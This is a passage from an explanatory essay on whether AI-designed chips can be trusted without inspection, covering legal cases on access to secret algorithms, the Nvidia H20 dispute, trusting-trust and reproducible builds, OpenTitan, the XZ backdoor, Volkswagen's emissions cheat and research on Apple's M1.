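The Digital Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference to AI-designed chips, because Article 14 covers human supervision of an AI system while it operates and does not give anyone the right to inspect what the system has made. For most chips, the Cyber Resilience Act lets regulators demand much more.

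### Breath tests, a prison sentence and a phone contract

Judges have had to decide whether people may examine secret technology that affects them. The best-known cases concern software, but people seeking to examine a chip would face much the same obstacles.

In *State v. Chun*, twenty people accused of drunk driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. A judge appointed to study the evidence found the machine reliable in February 2007, before outside experts had examined its source code. Draeger had resisted disclosing the code but then agreed to let it be examined under confidentiality. The defendants' experts called the code badly written, while Draeger's considered it sound.

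The examination found at least one error. Drivers normally gave two breath samples. If the readings were too far apart, they had to give a third, and the program could then report a wrong result. In March 2008 the state's Supreme Court accepted the Alcotest as generally reliable, but set conditions and ordered a correction for this error. The case is good evidence that access to code can reveal faults that studies of the whole machine missed. It also shows that a court can arrange such access without making the code public.

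In *State v. Loomis*, the workings of a program used in sentencing stayed secret. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. A program called COMPAS rated him as likely to reoffend, and the judge mentioned the rating when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its method of calculating the ratings as a trade secret. Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into the program, but he could not learn how much each one counted, and the court didn't know either.

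The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that the judge had other grounds for it and that a score must not decide a sentence by itself. It required future reports to warn judges that the company had not disclosed how it calculated the scores. Such a warning can help keep a judge from trusting a score too much, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the score is right.

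The cases differed in how much depended on the machine. An Alcotest reading above the legal limit was enough to prove the offence, whereas a COMPAS score was one consideration among several. A defendant who wanted to see inside a chip would probably need to show that the evidence relied heavily on it. If a court could not force a foreign chip designer to cooperate, it could still refuse to admit the evidence, which would give the police and the instrument's manufacturer a reason to press the designer for disclosure.

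European law gives individuals a firmer right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, argued that further details were a trade secret.

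In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the company had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not be. The company did not have to hand over the algorithm. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority.

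That arrangement would suit disputes about chips. A judge or an appointed expert could study the RTL code without competitors or the public seeing it. Engineers can also give the kind of explanation the Court described for some designs that nobody fully understands. For example, they can flip a pixel in a pattern and report how the signal changes, even though they can't say why the pattern works.

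The ruling covers automated decisions about people, however, and doesn't create a right to see chip designs. The customer was entitled to an explanation of her credit score, not of the processor that calculated it. A chip's design would matter in such a case only if there were reason to think the hardware had miscalculated.

### China and Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator said that American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown technology for Nvidia's chips as mature, and that members of Congress wanted to require tracking in exported chips. It told Nvidia to explain any such security risks in the H20 and provide evidence. It published no test showing that the H20 contained either function.

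Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that a built-in shutdown control would help hackers. Neither side suggested that AI had added a hidden function, but the dispute is a useful test of what an owner could prove if someone made that accusation about an AI-designed chip.

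A trusted server can track a chip that has no satellite receiver by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Many processors already store keys and sign messages for ordinary security, so an inspector could find all the necessary circuits without learning whether anyone intended to use them for tracking.

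China could have tested some of the allegation without Nvidia's files. The operator of a server containing an H20 can record the server's traffic, and might catch the chip sending its location to an outside server or obeying a shutdown message. Running the server on a network with no outside connection would block both. These tests would not rule out a shutdown function that waited for a certain date or a rare sequence of instructions, but a message captured from a real H20 would have been much better evidence than speeches in Congress.

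Nvidia could have offered more evidence, but only by disclosing a great deal. Inspectors with the RTL code could try to prove that no outside message can switch the chip off except through a documented command. They would also need the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and a way to confirm that the finished silicon matched the code. They would have to examine software updates too, since Nvidia could use one to add a new function. Nvidia had good reason not to give its most valuable secrets to a government that was supporting its Chinese competitors, and American export rules might have forbidden the disclosure.

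In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before new American restrictions interrupted sales. Nvidia sold only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, after Washington had begun granting licences. Security was probably not the only reason, because China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

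China could therefore reject the H20 without proving anything about it. The power to stop the chip was the only one of the three conditions for meaningful oversight that the regulator clearly met. A large buyer can demand access as a condition of sale, as Britain did when it had Huawei open its evaluation centre, but most customers are too small to try.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that customers could install to confirm which country their chips were in, partly by measuring the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for its newer Blackwell chips. The software shows that a manufacturer can add tracking to a chip after selling it, but it doesn't show that the H20 had a hidden tracking function.

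## The reply that people already use devices nobody has vetted

People who buy a phone don't check the chips inside it, and few of them could. Defenders of AI-designed chips can use this fact in three replies. One is that critics who accept unvetted phones are inconsistent if they object to AI-designed chips. Another is that complete vetting was never possible, so an AI-designed chip lacks nothing that other chips have. A more practical reply is that people don't need to inspect a device if they can rely on its maker's track record, the threat of lawsuits, competition between makers, and outside researchers who look for faults.

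### The charge of inconsistency

Some critics do apply a double standard, because they demand an explanation for every gate in an AI-designed processor but never asked for one when companies used ordinary synthesis tools. Their inconsistency doesn't make their concern wrong, just as a smoker's advice to his children not to smoke is still good. These critics could become consistent by accepting the AI-designed chip or by worrying more about the phone, and pointing out the double standard gives them no reason to choose acceptance.

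People's use of phones is also weak evidence that they consider them safe, because they can hardly buy a vetted one. In *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, on the bunniestudios blog, open-hardware designer Bunnie Huang described what a vetted device might look like. His team's project, Betrusted, has a keyboard that owners can inspect by holding it up to a light, and a black-and-white screen whose transistors are large enough to check with a USB microscope. It offers private text and voice chat, login codes and storage for digital currency, but no web browser, maps or app store. Huang wondered whether anyone would care enough to spend time verifying a device. Most people probably prefer a useful phone they can't check to a limited one they can. That is reasonable for a phone, but the same person might reasonably choose differently for a pacemaker.

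The comparison with phones is also wrong about who does the vetting. Phone buyers haven't checked the chips, but engineers at the companies that made them have, and buyers rely on those engineers. If AI writes both a chip's design and its tests, and no person examines either, buyers can't rely on an engineer having checked the chip. This doesn't apply to every AI-designed chip. Hickey read what his agents had proved about his processor, and engineers can test Jalapeño's 16-bit multiplier on every possible input.

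### Ken Thompson's lecture and the checks that remain

The best-known argument that complete vetting is impossible comes from Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system (not the Adrian Thompson who evolved circuits). In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Reading a program's source code is not enough, because the compiler could add something the source doesn't contain. Thompson said any program that handles other programs could do the same. He warned that hidden functions become harder to find at lower levels of a computer, and thought a well-made one in microcode, the instructions inside the processor itself, would be almost impossible to detect.

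Taken strictly, his conclusion rules out trust in every computer, since no one person has created one entirely. Every chip fails that test, so it can't help a buyer choose between two chips. The practical question is how much a person has to take on trust, and engineers have found several ways to reduce that amount.

David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, describes one that deals with compilers. Suppose a supplier provides a compiler, A, together with its source code, and a customer wants to know whether the two match. In the simplest case, where the supplier used A to compile its own source, the customer proceeds as follows:

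1. The customer compiles A's source code with an unrelated compiler, T. This produces a program, B, which should behave like A, although it consists of different instructions because T translates in its own way.
2. The customer uses B to compile A's source code again, which produces a program C.
3. The customer compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A does only what its source describes, then A and B follow the same translation rules, so they turn the same source into the same program and C is identical to A. If A contains something that isn't in its source, C will lack it and won't match A.

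An attacker could defeat the check only by corrupting T to match, and the customer can choose T after the attack. T can be a poor compiler, or even contain malicious code, as long as nothing hidden in it affects this comparison. Wheeler proved the method formally and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler that contained a deliberate attack.

A match establishes that the source code is an accurate guide to the compiler, but not that the compiler is harmless, so people still have to read the source. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly added code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. His method would not normally detect something like that.

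The choice of T also matters. Developers checked the compiler GNU Mes on three Linux distributions, each with a different major version of GCC, and got the same result every time. Wheeler welcomes this but considers it limited evidence, because the GCC versions are closely related and the distributions share many other components. Agreement between two AI models that check each other's chip designs can be limited evidence for the same reason.

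Reproducible builds extend the idea to ordinary programs. Holger Levsen (2026) explains in *reproduce.debian.net* that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can recreate the finished program exactly. When builds don't match, it is usually because the tools insert dates and folder names, as the British inspectors of Huawei's equipment found. Levsen reported in May 2026 that independent machines could reproduce about 97 to 98% of the next version of Debian, a free operating system, on the most common types of processor.

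That month Debian made reproducibility a requirement, according to its *bits from the release team* (2026). Debian now blocks new packages that aren't reproducible and existing ones that no longer are. In June the project Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration in which a computer installs a package only after two independent rebuilders have confirmed it. The computer's owner no longer has to trust Debian's own build machines, because an attacker would have to corrupt both rebuilders too. Levsen adds that insecure software is still insecure even if it can be reproduced perfectly.

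Chip designers can publish their source too. OpenTitan is a security chip that checks, when a device starts, that it is running authorised software. Google developed it over seven years with outside contributors, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains the design. Google announced in March 2026 that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the design's tests cover more than 90% of the code and of the listed behaviours, and over 40,000 tests run every night. Anyone can read the RTL code and look for behaviour that the tests leave out.

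Outsiders have also attacked the finished chip. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes how Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, exposed the silicon, fired lasers at it to cause errors, and took measurements that might reveal secret keys. The institute considers the design robust. It worked with Google and lowRISC, so its verdict isn't fully independent, and its public summary doesn't list which attacks succeeded. But the test programs are public, so another laboratory with the chip and the equipment could repeat the measurements.

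lowRISC's *OpenTitan* explains that a company building a chip from the OpenTitan design also needs analogue circuits, memories and power components from the factory, and software from the chip's vendor. These are usually proprietary, so a reader of the public code has to take them on trust, but that is much less than taking the whole chip on trust.

Huang makes a more basic objection to open chips, which is that users can't check that they received the version experts reviewed, as they can with software. Experts who review a program can publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one character of the file does. Users can then calculate the hash of their own copy in seconds and compare the two. With a chip, someone at the factory, or anyone who handles it on its way to the customer, could replace it with an altered one. Huang concludes that open hardware is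 "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware".

He is right about tampering, but his conclusion goes too far for design faults. If OpenTitan's designers had made a mistake in a permission check, every genuine chip would contain it, and someone reading the design could find it without examining a chip. The argument about AI-designed chips mainly concerns design faults.

Huang has since helped to make a chip that is easier to inspect. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* describes the chip, whose package allows inspection with infrared light. Because infrared passes through silicon, a camera can photograph the circuits without destroying the chip, though the images are too coarse to show single transistors. Huang has published the RTL code for everything that computes on data. The closed parts, such as the USB connection and the voltage regulators, mostly pass data or power along, and a tester can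 compare their inputs with their outputs.

A reader of Huang's announcement looked at that code and asked about its encryption circuit, which appeared to use a protective technique that researchers had shown in 2005 to be insecure. Huang replied that he had not designed that circuit and that the reader might well be right. Crossbar, which designed most of the chip, later published a response. Whoever is right, an outsider raised a specific doubt about a commercial security chip, which he could not have done if the design were secret.

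Huang also explains why few companies follow this example. As he understands the certification rules for security chips, a flaw counts as more serious if public code makes it easier to find. An open chip can therefore score lower than a closed chip with the same flaw, which matters to companies because banks and governments buy certified chips.

All these checks work on AI-designed products too, if the owner publishes the source. Publishing it helps less when the design is unexplained, because readers understand less of it, but they can still rerun the tests and proofs.

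### XZ and the half-second delay

Most people rely on track records, lawsuits, competition and researchers instead of inspection, and this often works. For instance, competition and publicity pushed Intel to replace the faulty Pentium. Two attempts to hide something in software show more clearly when these substitutes fail.

Many Linux systems depend on XZ, a free program for compressing files. In 2022 its maintainer, Lasse Collin, wrote on a public mailing list that he was struggling with his mental health and that a new developer, Jia Tan, might take on a bigger role. Reuters' *Why a near-miss cyberattack put US officials and the tech industry on edge* (2024) reports that by 2023 Tan was adding code to XZ directly. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes more than two years of diligent, useful work under that name. Then Tan planted a backdoor that would have let an attacker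 send hidden commands to other people's computers through SSH, a program for logging in remotely.

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024. According to The Intercept (2024), he was trying to improve his computer's performance when he noticed a program using more processing power than it should. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) measured a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it. He wrote that he was not a security researcher. The infected versions had been out for about five weeks and had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

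Relying on track record did harm here, because Tan had built one up in order to exploit it. Liability didn't deter Tan either, since nobody knew who Tan was, and a volunteer project that gives its work away has little to lose in court. Reading the public code would probably not have exposed the backdoor, because one part was only in the packages that the project released and the rest was in files that looked like test data. A reproducible build would not have caught it either, because anyone who rebuilt the program from those packages would have reproduced the backdoor.

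An outsider did find it, and the software's open code helped him trace the cause and helped others confirm it quickly. But the discovery depended on the attacker having chosen a slow method. Freund could also compare the new version with an older, faster one, whereas a newly designed chip has no older version. A hidden function that waits for a rare signal might not slow the chip down at all.

### Volkswagen's road tests

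Volkswagen's secret lasted longer. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars while driving them on American roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had passed laboratory tests. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

The researchers didn't have the source code, but they didn't need it because the law limited the cars' emissions, which they could measure. They took their measurements in conditions that Volkswagen's software did not recognise as a test. The software checked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned, and reduced the pollution controls whenever the car seemed to be on a road.

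However, the road tests didn't show why the emissions were so high. The results came out in May 2014, and for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It admitted the truth to American regulators in September 2015, after they threatened not to approve its diesel cars for the following year. By then it had sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide, and the first had been on American roads since 2008. Moritz Contag and colleagues did not publish their analysis of the code responsible until 2017. They had found the code by studying copies of the engine software.

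A large company with a good reputation had cheated for years despite the threat of heavy penalties, which eventually came to more than $30 billion. Competition didn't stop it, because drivers can't see nitrogen oxides and had no reason to switch to a cleaner brand. The researchers supplied the evidence, but the company didn't admit to cheating until it was pressed by a regulator that could keep its cars off the market. Having human designers didn't prevent the cheating either, since the engineers who wrote the software knew what it was for.

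The case shows why chip inspectors should measure a chip in ordinary use as well as on the standard tests, and keep some of their own tests secret. Both precautions matter even if nobody intends to cheat, because a design can do better on the tests used to tune it than on others, as Frostbite did.

### An operating system for studying chips

Outside researchers find processors harder to test than exhaust fumes because they don't always know what to measure. Joseph Ravichandran and Mengjia Yan point out in *Fractal* that makers usually don't document how a processor isolates one program from another, so researchers have to work it out by timing carefully chosen instructions. Other programs disturb these measurements on an ordinary operating system, and moving an experiment into the kernel, the system's privileged core, changes many conditions at once.

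Ravichandran and Yan of MIT therefore wrote their own operating system, Fractal, and presented it in 2026. It runs with no other software on the machine and can switch an experiment between ordinary and privileged mode without changing the instructions or their addresses. If the result changes, the difference in privilege must be the reason.

They tried it on Apple's M1 processor, which had been on sale since 2020. Like the processors that Spectre affected, the M1 predicts which instructions will come next. Apple had added a protection to stop ordinary programs from steering these predictions in the kernel. MIT's *To study how chips really work* reports that the protection works only in part. The processor doesn't run the instructions the program chose, but it does load them into the cache, where the program can detect them by timing. The M1 also sometimes treats an ordinary instruction as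 a jump to another part of the program, which researchers had previously shown only on Intel and AMD processors.

Fractal also corrected an earlier study, which had found that another kind of guess was open to interference on the M1's fast cores but not on its energy-saving ones. Ravichandran and Yan found no protection on either. Apple's operating system had probably moved the earlier experiment between core types without the researchers knowing.

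These results are good evidence that outsiders can learn a lot about a secret design, and the MIT researchers reported them to Apple. But the process is slow, and more than five years after the M1 went on sale, outsiders were still correcting one another about how it worked. Apple's engineers could presumably have answered some of the questions from their files. In August 2026, MIT News reported that another group had found a mistaken assumption behind many of the defences companies had built since Spectre.

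Researchers can also study only the chips they can get. Anyone can buy a computer with an M1, but OpenAI designed Jalapeño for its own use. Outsiders can't run Fractal on a processor in somebody else's data centre, and customers who see only a chatbot's answers can't compare one processor with another. Without such tests and comparisons, people lose much of what is supposed to replace inspection.

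### What is different about AI-designed chips

The comparison with existing devices also fails if AI-designed chips differ from them in a way that matters. Critics can point to four differences: the same flaw may spread to many products, companies can produce designs faster than anyone can study them, nobody can patch a manufactured chip, and there is no human designer to answer questions.

Flaws already spread widely without AI, as Meltdown did across years of Intel processors. Companies also buy many of their circuits from the same few suppliers. Domenec Forte, an engineering professor at the University of Florida, says in Tom's Hardware's *AI's chipmaking frontier may face patent infringement hurdles* that AI "mostly amplifies existing problems". He was talking about copied designs, which he said AI could spread across thousands of chips before anyone noticed, but a faulty design could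 spread the same way.

AI can make shared faults harder to trace, though. When engineers find a fault in a licensed circuit, the supplier knows which customers have it. If two competitors ask the same model for a fast adder and both receive the same faulty circuit, neither has any reason to warn the other. Companies could reduce this problem by recording which model and version wrote each block. With patents and licences in mind, Forte also suggests that owners deposit encrypted designs in a shared repository, where trusted AI agents could look for copying without revealing the originals. Such a repository could also show who else has a faulty circuit.

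Design speed is a more serious difference for outsiders than for the chip's owner. An AI agent designed the small processor VerCore in 12 hours, and at that rate a company could design 730 such processors a year. The cost of masks would keep it from manufacturing nearly that many advanced chips. Mask costs are less of a limit for small chips that share a manufacturing run, as Hickey's did, and for FPGAs, which need no new masks.

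AI also speeds up the owner's checks. Simon Moore, a professor of computer engineering at Cambridge, told Tom's Hardware that using AI to run tests and look for possible failures was "a bit of a no-brainer", because established tools can measure whether a new test improves coverage. But tests with full coverage can still miss a fault, and outside researchers may not speed up as much. If companies sell five times as many kinds of processor and the number of researchers stays the same, each kind will get a fifth of the attention unless AI helps the researchers too.

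All chips are hard to patch. "Once you ship the chip, you ship the chip," Moore said. But engineers can often work around a flaw in software, as Espressif did when it switched off its debugging commands and as other companies did after Spectre, with some loss of speed. Engineers can also design a feature so that it can be switched off if it doesn't work. Huang promised Crossbar this when he added his own processor core to its chip. A company could require the same of every feature that an AI agent adds, although that wouldn't help with a fault in a part the chip needs in order to work.

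Moore says that most manufacturers don't let AI make decisions about a chip's architecture, because those decisions are the hardest to undo. This precaution is sensible but not universal. AI agents chose Frostbite's architecture, though Architect Labs can still change it before manufacture.

Having no human author matters most when people disagree about what a circuit is for. Tom's Hardware notes that human engineers can usually say where their ideas came from, while AI may leave no such trail. But human authors sometimes leave, forget or lie. Nobody could question Jia Tan, and Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for over a year. A company can keep every prompt, draft and test result from an AI system's work, which would be a fuller record than most engineers leave. Adrian Thompson and Layzell used a record of this kind to work out how the evolved tone circuit had developed. The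 record helps only if the company keeps it and lets investigators see it.

Forte would treat an AI designer "like a brilliant new hire" and check everything it produces. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow for long. Tan was also a brilliant newcomer, and XZ's developers gave Tan more freedom as the good work accumulated. Engineers who have approved a hundred correct designs from an AI system may well check the next one less carefully.

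If a chip injures someone, the manufacturer can't escape liability because AI designed it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, makes this liability easier to enforce. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and the product is so complex that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove.

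A manufacturer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is based on the best knowledge available anywhere, so a company can't use this defence just because its own engineers didn't understand the design. The directive therefore gives companies a financial reason to study unexplained chips before selling them.

Liability still has gaps. The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not a business's lost profits. A victim who never suspects the chip will not sue its maker, so the maker of a chip that secretly leaks passwords may never face a claim. A start-up can also go bankrupt before it pays, so a hospital that relies on its promise to cover any harm should ask for proof of insurance before buying the device.
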